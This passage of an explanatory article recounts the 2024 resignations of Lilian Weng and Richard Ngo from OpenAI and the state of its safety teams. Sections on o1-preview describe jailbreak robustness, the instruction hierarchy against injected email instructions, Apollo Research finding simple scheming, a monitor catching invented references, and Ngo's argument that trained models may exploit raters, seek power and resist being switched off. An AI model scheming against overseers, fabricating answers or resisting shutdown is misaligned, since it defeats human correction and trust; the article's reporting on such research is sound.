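# The resignations of Lilian Weng and Richard Ngo from OpenAI, November 2024

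## OpenAI's safety staff and the departures before November 2024

In November 2024, two people who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, resigned. Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety, announced her departure on 8 November and made no criticisms. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, the study of the rules, institutions and company decisions that shape how people build and use AI, announced his on 13 November. He wrote that it had become harder to trust that his work would benefit the world.

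The resignations of Weng and Ngo drew more attention than two departures from a company of about 1,700 people normally would because of what had happened at OpenAI over the previous year. The board had dismissed its chief executive and taken him back, the company had closed two teams concerned with the long-term risks of AI, and many of the people best known for working on those risks had left.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

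OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. OpenAI's *Our structure* still says the mission guides everything the company does.

By 2019 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company. Returns to investors and employees were capped, at 100 times their stake for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without one could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. On paper, a few directors with no financial stake could therefore overrule or dismiss the executives of what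 became one of the most valuable startups in the world.

The company then had about 100 staff, who worked on capabilities, safety or policy. As it grew, the safety and policy work split into teams with quite different jobs.

### What the safety teams were for

In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry (2023), who headed the Preparedness team, described safety work at OpenAI as a spectrum. At one end, the Safety Systems team tried to stop people from exploiting OpenAI's own systems to do harm. At the other, the Superalignment team worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness worked between the two, tracking how much harm people could do with AI as it improved.

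Weng led Safety Systems until November 2024. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI Safety* describes the team's purpose as making sure that models are safe and dependable, including once they are in public use, so it was the team closest to the product.

The Superalignment team worked on how to align AI much smarter than people, a problem that no product yet posed. Chatbots are usually trained towards the answers that people rate highly. That works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that they would not be able to do so reliably with such AI. The team planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the remaining work. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems' output, search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of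 it inside a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which worked on policy. He advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company was ready to handle increasingly powerful AI, and whether the rest of the world was, including through regulation of companies like OpenAI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for weaknesses, and with driving its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests behind them.

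Safety work on current models has an obvious business case, since customers do not want a chatbot that insults them or helps someone write malware. In *OpenAI*, a post on the May 2024 departures, the blogger thezvi made this point about the safety work outside Superalignment, which he estimated at about 20 people. By the end of October 2024, OpenAI had closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness, while Safety Systems continued.

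### November 2023 to October 2024

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive because, according to OpenAI (2023), he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The remaining directors were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit, and within days Altman had a deal to return. D'Angelo kept his seat on the board, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost theirs, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. In a message to staff that OpenAI made public, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee" and thanked the leadership team by first name. The list included Mira, Bob, Lilian, Miles, Jan and John, all of whom had resigned by the middle of the following November.

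It is still hard to say whether the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board. That May, Toner said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's few formal safety processes. The two accounts can both be true, since being misinformed about safety could have caused the board to lose trust in him.

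Sutskever and Leike, who had led the Superalignment team together, left in mid-May 2024, a day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", while Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved the team the same week and folded its work into other research.

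Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months. But Leike's complaint does not depend on how the 20% was calculated, because he was describing work he could not get done at the time.

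OpenAI's exit contracts became public the same week. The company had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. A second clause forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, refused and gave up a stake that thezvi put at 85% of his family's net worth. Altman promised to fix the provision that let OpenAI cancel equity and said he had not known about it, which critics did not believe. Later that month, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from the promise unless it also bound the company.

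The contracts make the departures harder to interpret. If a person who left before late May 2024 stayed silent or praised OpenAI, the reason may have been their opinion or their contract. William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher who resigned in February, answered "no comment" when people asked why he left. Weng and Ngo left after the change, so there is less reason for this doubt about their statements.

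John Schulman, another cofounder, left for rival Anthropic in August. In September Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and research vice president Barret Zoph left. None of the three worked mainly on safety, though Meyer (2024) notes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Murati often had to settle arguments between the safety researchers and the commercial side. One dispute was over GPT-4o, which staff had nine days to test for safety before launch.

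Also in September, reports emerged of a plan to loosen the 2019 structure and turn the company into a more conventional for-profit business. Soon afterwards, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that reportedly depended on the change. OpenAI (2024) made its public case for a new structure only at the end of December. Staff deciding in autumn 2024 whether to stay could not have known that the version it adopted in October 2025 would leave the nonprofit in control.

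Brundage announced his resignation on 23 October, after more than six years. He wanted to influence AI from outside the industry, with more freedom to publish and less bias, and he felt he had already told the executives and the board much of what he had to say. Meyer wrote that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on his research. Brundage put it more mildly, saying that he thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but that "for me the constraints have become too much".

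He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he encouraged people to work there. OpenAI replied that it was excited to learn from his independent work, and it offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Meyer suggests that Brundage also had a more ordinary motive for leaving, since OpenAI had hired senior policy executives above and around him and had just given his economic research group to one of them. The rest of the AGI Readiness team, which included Ngo, moved to other teams.

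| Left (2024) | Name | Role | Stated reason | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | William Saunders | Researcher, Superalignment | None ("no comment") | Independent; public critic of OpenAI |
| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher, Superalignment | OpenAI fired him, alleging a leak | Independent writing on AI and China |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around AGI | Independent; public critic of OpenAI |
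| May | Ilya Sutskever | Cofounder, chief scientist, co-lead of Superalignment | A personal project; confident in OpenAI | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| May | Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-lead of Superalignment | Safety had come second to products | Anthropic |
| August | John Schulman | Cofounder | To focus more on AI safety | Anthropic |
| September | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Time for her own exploration | Founded Thinking Machines Lab |
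| September | Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | A break | No new post at first |
| September | Barret Zoph | Vice president of research | A personal career decision | Thinking Machines Lab |
| October | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Independence and freedom to publish | Nonprofit policy research |

Only Leike and Kokotajlo said they left because of OpenAI's conduct on safety. Aschenbrenner did not choose to leave, though his case is open to argument because thezvi thought the alleged leak was technical and harmless, and noted that people described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Listing all ten as "safety departures" obscures most of these differences.

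### How many safety staff left?

The best-known figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024) in August 2024, for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", not a coordinated walkout.

Kokotajlo's figures were approximate, and he had left OpenAI four months earlier, though he still had friends there. They cover people working on the long-term risks of AGI but not those who kept current models safe, so they are a poor guide to most of Weng's team. Some of the people who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. A fall from 30 to 16 means 14 departures. Goldman names ten people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Adding Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired together with Aschenbrenner,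 makes 14, but Goldman does not give a full list and the match may be a coincidence.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute or otherwise address the number of people who had left.

By October Meyer was using the figure more loosely, writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had gone. That is a much wider group than the one Kokotajlo counted. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the two men's fight over the company, reports a later statement by Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director who chairs the board's safety committee. Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, including work on guardrails, evaluations,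 investigations and the written rules for how models should behave. He also said that other teams had taken over some of the research of the two dissolved ones.

Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. A larger company will have more resignations of every kind, so a lengthening list of departures proves little. But if Kokotajlo's numbers are roughly right, the group he counted fell from about 4% of the staff to about 1%, and it shrank in absolute terms while nearly all the rest of the company grew.

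These departures may have exceeded ordinary turnover, though researchers at AI companies change jobs often and rivals were competing for these people. Four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 allow a rough comparison. They list 29 authors then at OpenAI, perhaps with some double counting, and only five were still there by October 2024, which means about a third of those remaining left each year. At that rate, a team of 30 would have lost about seven people between January and late August 2024, and Kokotajlo's figures imply twice as many. The comparison is weak because the numbers are small and because several of the 29 left together to found Anthropic, so the rate itself reflects more than ordinary turnover.

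A proper answer would require knowing the rate at which OpenAI's other researchers left over the same months, and how many safety researchers it hired or moved between teams. It would also require knowing why people left, since a count doesn't distinguish those who were fired from those who left for a better offer or in protest. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready "to handle all that entails".

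## Lilian Weng's resignation, 8 November 2024

Weng announced her resignation on X, and her last day was 15 November. She had been at OpenAI for almost seven years, starting in robotics and moving into safety through work on products.

### From robotics to safety

Before OpenAI, Weng was a data scientist and software engineer at companies including Facebook, Dropbox and Affirm, according to Rafieyan's Business Insider profile, *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*. She joined OpenAI in 2018 and spent about two and a half years on the robotics team, which was trying to get a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube.

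In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, including Weng, trained a program to control a five-fingered robotic hand. Existing software could already work out which faces to turn, but turning them without dropping the cube was hard. The team trained the program entirely in simulation, because learning by trial and error on a real hand would have been slow and expensive. Since no simulation matches reality exactly, they varied the simulated world at random and widened the variation automatically as the program improved. A program that can handle thousands of such variations is more likely to work on a real hand.

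OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube* gives a success rate of 60%, or 20% for the hardest scrambles. These figures come from only ten trials, in which the best version of the system completed half of a standard scramble six times and a whole one twice. That version used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the system completed half a scramble twice and never a whole one.

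At the start of 2021, Weng took over Applied AI Research, a team that turned language models into products. VOI's *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI* reports that she later credited the team with the first versions of several developer services, including one for moderating content. In OpenAI's interview *The power of continuous learning* (2022), the projects she said she was proudest of from this period were all about safety. Her team had built tests of how readily a model produced hateful, sexual or violent text, and a classifier to detect such text. Weng also worked on bias in the image generator DALL·E, which drew only women when asked for a nurse and only white people when asked for a professor. "The most urgent challenges right now are alignment and safety," she said.

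The classifier became OpenAI's moderation service. Some kinds of harmful content are rare, so a random sample of real traffic contains few examples to learn from. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), on which Weng was a lead author, addressed this with active learning, in which software selects the most useful examples for people to label.

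After releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI combined its work on the safety of released models in one team, Safety Systems, and put Weng in charge. By November 2024 the team had more than 80 people.

Her responsibilities grew again in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI moved Madry from the Preparedness team to a research project. Altman said that Weng and another executive, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, would take over the team "as part of unifying our safety work" (Kaur and Biswas, 2024, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*). A researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would reportedly manage much of the work, so Weng's role there may have been mostly supervisory. In August OpenAI made her vice president of research and safety. Rafieyan describes a wider effort to consolidate safety research under her and says she also served on the board's safety and security committee.

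### The farewell note

Weng gave her reason for leaving in one sentence, saying that after seven years she felt "ready to reset and explore something new". She did not say what that would be. Much of the rest of the note described what her teams had built. She wrote that she was "so proud of everyone on the Safety Systems team" and had "extremely high confidence that the team will continue thriving", as quoted in AiNews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. She noted how fast OpenAI was growing and wished her colleagues well. She did not complain about the company's leadership, its priorities or the resources her team received.

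An OpenAI spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the company deeply appreciated Weng's contributions to "breakthrough safety research" and was confident that Safety Systems would continue to play a key role. OpenAI said it was working on a transition plan to replace her. Johannes Heidecke, who had been at the company since 2021, took over the team before the end of the year, according to The Next Web.

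### What the team had achieved

Weng's first claim was that the team had taught models when to refuse a request and when not to. Developers usually do this by paying people to rate a model's answers, and they have to write instructions precise enough for different raters to agree. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), which Weng co-wrote, describes a way to rely less on those ratings. Researchers break the rules into short statements that an AI model can check one at a time, such as that an answer contains an apology or judgemental language. A formula turns the results into a safety score, which researchers combine with a separate helpfulness score during training. Under one example rule, the best refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Judgemental language lowers the score, and an answer that contains the forbidden content ranks last.

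She also wrote that the team had made models harder to manipulate. One defence concerned whose instructions a model should follow. An assistant that reads a user's email takes instructions from the company that built it and from the user, but an email may also contain text that a stranger wrote to look like an instruction. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares this to a computer on which every program has full control, building on an analogy that Weng had used in 2023. The researchers trained the model to rank its sources of instructions and obey the higher-ranked one when they conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits this work as the first attempt to fix the problem through training, but says the vulnerability remains in nearly every setting where people use language models.

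#### Did o1-preview resist jailbreaks?

In her note, Weng singled out o1-preview, which OpenAI had released on 12 September 2024, as unusually resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Unlike GPT-4o, o1-preview wrote out a chain of reasoning before it answered, and OpenAI had taught it the company's safety rules and how to reason about them. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published the day o1-preview was released. They run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

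| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to ordinary harmful requests | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Safe answers to harder cases, including jailbreaks | 0.714 | 0.934 |
| Safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreaks in StrongREJECT, an academic test | 0.220 | 0.840 |
| Safety against jailbreaks written by people | 0.770 | 0.960 |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests that sound harmful (XSTest) | 0.924 | 0.976 |

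These are large improvements, and the last row matters as much as the others, because a model could score perfectly on the first four by refusing everything. One figure is uncertain, because the model's system card, also dated 12 September, gives GPT-4o 0.86 on the jailbreaks written by people (OpenAI, 2024), while the release post gives 0.77. The share of failures therefore fell from either 14% or 23% to 4%.

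o1-preview did much worse in another test reported in the system card. Outside testers used automated methods to look for ways around the model's refusals, and it resisted them only 44% of the time. The smaller o1-mini resisted them 15% of the time. OpenAI concluded that robustness against jailbreaks "remains a challenge". Weng's claim therefore holds as a comparison with GPT-4o on OpenAI's own tests, most of which used already known jailbreaks, but it does not mean that o1-preview was hard to jailbreak for someone who kept trying.

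It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the safety team's work. In an OpenAI paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without training them against the attacks being tested. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. Some of the gain may have come from reasoning itself, and the September scores don't separate that from the team's work. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models when attackers could not see the reasoning, but longer reasoning made the models easier to attack when they could. OpenAI showed users of o1-preview only a summary of its reasoning.

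#### Testing, moderation and monitoring

The note also listed testing before release. For o1-preview, outside experts began probing early versions in August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and its evaluation ended on 9 September. METR did not find the model better at acting on its own than the best public model, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had. Another organisation, Apollo Research, found that o1-preview could do simple scheming, meaning it could game its overseers in pursuit of a goal. Apollo did not believe this could lead to catastrophe, but it recommended basic monitoring for scheming when models worked as agents in high-stakes settings, both to understand the risk from current models and to prepare for more capable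 ones.

OpenAI's internal safety advisory group rated the model a medium risk overall, the highest rating at which the company's rules allowed a release. The medium ratings were for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. As a precaution, the group gave the same ratings before and after the model's safety training. The testing was broad for its time, but the testers had only six days with the model and said they could not establish its limits.

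The public moderation model is the easiest of the team's achievements to verify, since any developer could use it for free. In September 2024, OpenAI launched a new version, based on GPT-4o, that could check images as well as text. It beat its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). Weng is named in the acknowledgements but not as an author. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* refers readers to her 2022 paper for how the company builds its training data, and active learning is still part of the method.

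Monitoring was less mature. OpenAI used GPT-4o to check o1-preview's reasoning and answers to about 100,000 artificial prompts for deception. The monitor flagged 0.8% of the answers. In about half of those, the reasoning suggested that o1-preview knew its answer was wrong, most often because it was asked for references it couldn't look up and invented plausible ones. The monitor had been 92% accurate on a small set of known examples, so it could easily have missed some deceptive answers and flagged some honest ones, which makes 0.8% only a rough estimate. OpenAI called the monitor rudimentary and warned that a model's written reasoning might not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer.

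### Was Weng a safety critic?

Some of the press treated her departure as another sign of trouble at OpenAI. AiNews, in an article written with help from ChatGPT, placed it in a series of exits that pointed to "potential internal concerns" about the balance between commercial goals and safety. A few days later, Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported Ngo's resignation as the latest in "a long list of departures of safety-minded employees" and named Weng as another. That is literally true, since Weng obviously cared about safety. But readers who see her name next to Leike's and Ngo's will probably assume that she shared their complaints, although she had voiced none.

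People who left OpenAI in protest could say so publicly. In May, Leike wrote on X that he and the leadership had "finally reached a breaking point", according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI's standard exit contract still forbade criticism at the time. Weng left almost six months after the company had dropped that clause, and she praised her colleagues on X.

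Her position in the company also makes a protest less likely. OpenAI had expanded her authority twice in the months before she left, whereas Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power. Leike also complained partly that OpenAI put products before research on future AI, but Weng's team existed to make products safe. Still, a promotion shows only that the leadership trusted Weng. She may have had less trust in them, or she may have accepted the job and then disliked it.

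Her silence is weak evidence, because a satisfied executive and an unhappy one might well have written the same note. Weng was responsible for the safety of OpenAI's models, so public criticism of their safety would have reflected on her own work and on the 80 people she was leaving behind. Loyalty to them could explain the tone, whatever she thought of the leadership. A contract could too, since agreements that also bound the company survived the change in May, and a vice president can negotiate one more easily than most employees. Whether Weng had such an agreement is not public. She also expressed confidence specifically in the Safety Systems team, which she could have done while doubting the people above it. All of this is conjecture, not evidence that she had such doubts.

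Her departure also doesn't need a special explanation. If about a third of OpenAI's researchers left each year, the rough rate implied by Brundage's old papers, fewer than one in ten would still be there after six years. She may have been tired or already had plans with Murati, with whom she later founded Thinking Machines Lab, but she gave neither reason at the time. Her return to OpenAI in July 2026, reported in Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026), makes it somewhat less likely that she left in protest, though she and the company could both have changed in the meantime. She was much more specific when she left Thinking Machines that month, writing that the stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically", according to The Next Web.

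The press had a better argument that does not depend on Weng's motives: between May and November 2024, the leaders of Superalignment, Preparedness, AGI Readiness and Safety Systems all left the company or moved to other work. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still work on safety in his new role, and the Safety Systems team continued. But Weng had been one of the two executives who took over Preparedness from Madry, so that team lost a leader for the second time in four months.

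## Richard Ngo's resignation, 13 November 2024

Ngo announced his resignation to colleagues in a post on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service, and shared the post on X. He was more critical than Weng had been five days earlier, but his criticism was so mild that people later disagreed about what he had objected to.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, then machine learning at Cambridge. The Org lists him as a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from October 2018 to September 2020. In Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers* (2026), a podcast interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, Ngo said he worked there with Leike on early experiments in training AI from human feedback, using simulated robots and mazes. Companies later trained chatbots in a similar way.

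Before he resigned from OpenAI, Ngo had already left DeepMind to think by himself about what AGI meant and why it might threaten humanity. He had found people there more confused about these questions than he had expected. He decided to leave before he had another job, and spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning.

He also became one of the field's main teachers. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) introduced him as the designer of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and discussed his report on the case for worrying about AGI.

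Ngo wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. The paper argues that the usual way of training AI could produce a dangerous AGI without anyone intending it. Developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, but people make mistakes, so a model that can tell it is in training may get more reward by exploiting those mistakes than by doing what people want. It may also learn goals that differ from its developers' goals, and most goals are easier to achieve if the model has more power and nobody can switch it off. Such a model could behave well for as long as its developers were able to correct it.

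Ngo joined OpenAI in September 2021. He told Hsu that Altman had contacted him on Facebook, looking for an in-house futurist. Ngo worked on governance under Brundage. In a December 2022 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he told Wiblin that his team was trying to work out how advanced AI might be regulated. Ngo met Altman regularly and felt little of the usual pressure to do particular kinds of research.

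### The message to colleagues

Ngo wrote that there was "no single main driver of my decision," according to the trade news site Data Center Dynamics. He said he was following his manager, Brundage, who had left three weeks earlier. OpenAI had also just disbanded their team. That could have led him to look for a new job without any quarrel with the company, though he did not give it as a reason.

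He then wrote that he still had many "unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", and that these had made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. He did not name the events. Twelve months before his message was mid-November 2023, within days of Altman's removal, so he very probably had that in mind. The exit contracts, the end of the Superalignment team and the plan to restructure the company belong to the same period. The restructuring is a plausible candidate because Ngo signed a court brief about it in 2025, but the brief does not show what he was thinking about when he left.

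Ngo's complaint that he had unanswered questions is weaker than Leike's outright statement that safety had come second to products. Still, Ngo had better access to the chief executive than most employees, and after a year he did not have the answers he wanted.

Ngo wrote that OpenAI had been "insanely ambitious" in taking on the mission of making AGI go well. The "making AGI" part now seemed "well on track". But he and others had gradually realised that helping with the "go well" part "in a robustly positive way" was much harder than they had thought, especially for existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Work is robustly positive if it helps under most assumptions about how AI will develop and doesn't backfire if one of them is wrong.

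Ngo also warned that the scale of what AGI might bring "can easily amplify people's biases, rationalizations, and tribalism". He did not specify which people he meant. An executive who expects AGI to transform the world can use that belief to justify almost anything that keeps the company ahead, and a safety researcher with the same belief may start to treat everyone at the company as an opponent. Ngo's later remarks suggest that he meant both groups. In 2026 he told Hsu that people often approach AI risks by asking what a belief would mean for them, or whether it would make them one of the "doomers", and that he had tried to do this less himself.

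Much of the message was friendly. Transformer quotes Ngo as saying he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI "despite all the ups and downs", and reports that his concerns were not his only reason for leaving. He was not immediately looking for another job and planned to do "mostly-independent" research on AI governance and alignment.

Brundage had also wanted independence, partly because OpenAI restricted what he could publish. Ngo told Hsu that he had a lot of intellectual freedom at the company, but he favored working alone because he thought even subtle pressures inside an institution affect what people work on. He gave the example of professors who are free to study anything once they have tenure but continue with the same research.

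He ended by telling his colleagues he expected the stakes to keep rising. He hoped they would respond with integrity, thoughtfulness and "clarity around when and how decisions actually serve the mission". That wording implies that some decisions at OpenAI might not serve it, but he gave no examples. He seems to have assumed that most of his readers would stay at the company.

### Doubts about OpenAI and doubts about helping

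Ngo had questions about the past twelve months at OpenAI, but he also doubted whether people could reliably help AGI go well. Taking the same work to an employer he trusted more, as Leike and Schulman did when they joined Anthropic, could have addressed his questions about OpenAI but not this broader doubt. Even a well-run company with good intentions might do safety work that made things worse.

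Two things he said to Hsu in 2026 help explain how that could happen, though they don't prove what he had in mind in 2024. First, he said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each taken AGI more seriously than the one before and claimed to care more about safety. Ngo thought the claim was true by many measures. But taking AGI seriously also made a company much better at building it, so people who founded a lab out of concern about AGI could end up bringing it closer.

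His second example was bioweapons. People worried about an AI takeover often talk to officials about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, because that danger is easier to understand. One response is to let fewer people control powerful AI. If a takeover is the greater danger, this could be exactly the wrong thing to do, because it puts all the power in one place for an AI to seize.

A reasonable reply to the first example is that if other companies are going to build AGI anyway, one more safety researcher will hardly change when it arrives and may still make it safer. Ngo could accept this and still have his doubt. He wrote that contributing was harder than he had realised, not that it was impossible, and he told Hsu that he wanted to spend his career on the problem.

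His field also had no good way to measure success. Weng could cite test results showing that o1-preview resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, but nobody can run a similar test to find out whether a governance paper has reduced the chance of human extinction. A researcher in Ngo's position could therefore work for years without knowing whether the work had helped.

Transformer quoted Ngo's sentence about the mission without the words "in a robustly positive way". The shortened version sounds like a complaint that OpenAI had made safety work difficult, but the full sentence is at least as much about how hard it is for anyone to know which work will help.

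### Reactions

Transformer called the departure "particularly symbolic" because Ngo was a vocal and influential figure who had worked on AI safety since 2018, long before most people took an interest in it. That seems fair. Weng's resignation probably mattered more to OpenAI's daily operations, since she ran a large team and Ngo was a researcher. But many people in the field knew the arguments about AGI partly through his writing and his course. Although he gave no advice about working at OpenAI, those considering a job there might well have taken his resignation as advice against it.

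Data Center Dynamics presented Ngo's resignation more as a story about turnover. It listed him among the high-profile departures since Altman's removal, alongside Murati, McGrew and Zoph, who had not worked mainly on safety. This showed how unsettled the company had been, but grouping Ngo with those executives makes his doubts about preventing existential risks look incidental.

To explain the loss of so many safety researchers, Altman later told the New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of "this traditional A.I.-safety stuff", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He was not talking about Ngo in particular, and a clash of outlooks does not explain Ngo's departure well. Altman had recruited Ngo and met him regularly, and Ngo wrote that he had enjoyed working at OpenAI. Ngo's stated doubts were about events at the company and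 how much good he could do.

### Leadership or safety policies?

The most detailed argument about Ngo's reasons came after 28 January 2025, when Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Ten people on the inside*, an essay about what a handful of concerned employees could do at an AI company that otherwise paid little attention to the dangers of AI. Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about whether safety staff had been quitting such companies to protest against poor safety policies.

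One participant thought that only one or two people had ever left a leading AI company for that reason, and that none of them had seen staying as a realistic option. Another replied that about six people had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. The second participant conceded that it was hard to say these people had quit because of safety policies, but thought they had certainly used their departures to protest against those policies. The examples of people who had left with a prominent public message included Ngo, Brundage and Saunders. Saunders is a poor example, since he at first declined to say why he had left.

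The first participant objected that neither Ngo nor Brundage had given safety policies as a reason. They argued that people might leave to work independently, or because they no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, neither of which would be a protest against a policy. The second participant agreed about Brundage's original statement but pointed to harsher things he had written since. They read Ngo's message very differently.

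A former OpenAI employee then joined the discussion. The commenter was probably Ngo, because the comment responds to a disagreement about his message and describes leaving OpenAI in the first person. The commenter said that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leadership had been a significant factor in leaving, and that bad safety policies had not.

The commenter wished OpenAI had better security measures but had not left over them. The commenter argued that someone leaving for that reason would have tried harder to find out what measures the company already had and raised specific objections internally before going. The commenter also sympathized with companies that did not know which safety policies to adopt, and admitted promoting some that were useful mainly as a costly signal of good intentions.

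The commenter accepted that a rule against making employees sign non-disparagement agreements could count as a safety policy, but preferred to see it as a matter of corporate governance. Another participant replied that "safety policies" had been meant in the broader sense, and that they might have misunderstood each other.

The two categories overlap. A contract that stops former employees from criticising a company can also stop the public from hearing about a danger. A company can replace a bad policy, but employees who distrust its leaders have less reason to believe that the new one will last. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard contracts about six months before Ngo left. If his unanswered questions included any about the contracts, this change had not been enough to answer them.

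If Ngo did write the comment, it was much more direct than his resignation message, in which he questioned whether his work would help but called nobody untrustworthy. He was more guarded again in 2026, when he told Hsu that Altman had an earnest mode and a "Machiavellian" one, and was so good at both that the change between them could shock people. Ngo said he was basing this on public events, not inside information.

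He also recalled that OpenAI's staff had argued over the non-disparagement agreements. Some said such contracts were fairly normal for a hedge fund, and others answered that OpenAI was not trying to be a hedge fund. Ngo thought it reasonable to hold the head of an AGI company to unusually high standards if that person expected to gain immense power. He did not tell Hsu whether Altman's conduct or the contracts had contributed to his decision to leave.

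## What Weng, Ngo and OpenAI's safety teams did next

### The former employees' court brief

Five months after resigning, Ngo publicly opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure. On 11 April 2025, he and 11 other former employees asked a federal judge in California for permission to file an amicus brief, which offers a court the views of people who are not parties to a lawsuit. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company and Altman, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. OpenAI had countersued that week, accusing Musk of trying to slow it down for his own benefit.

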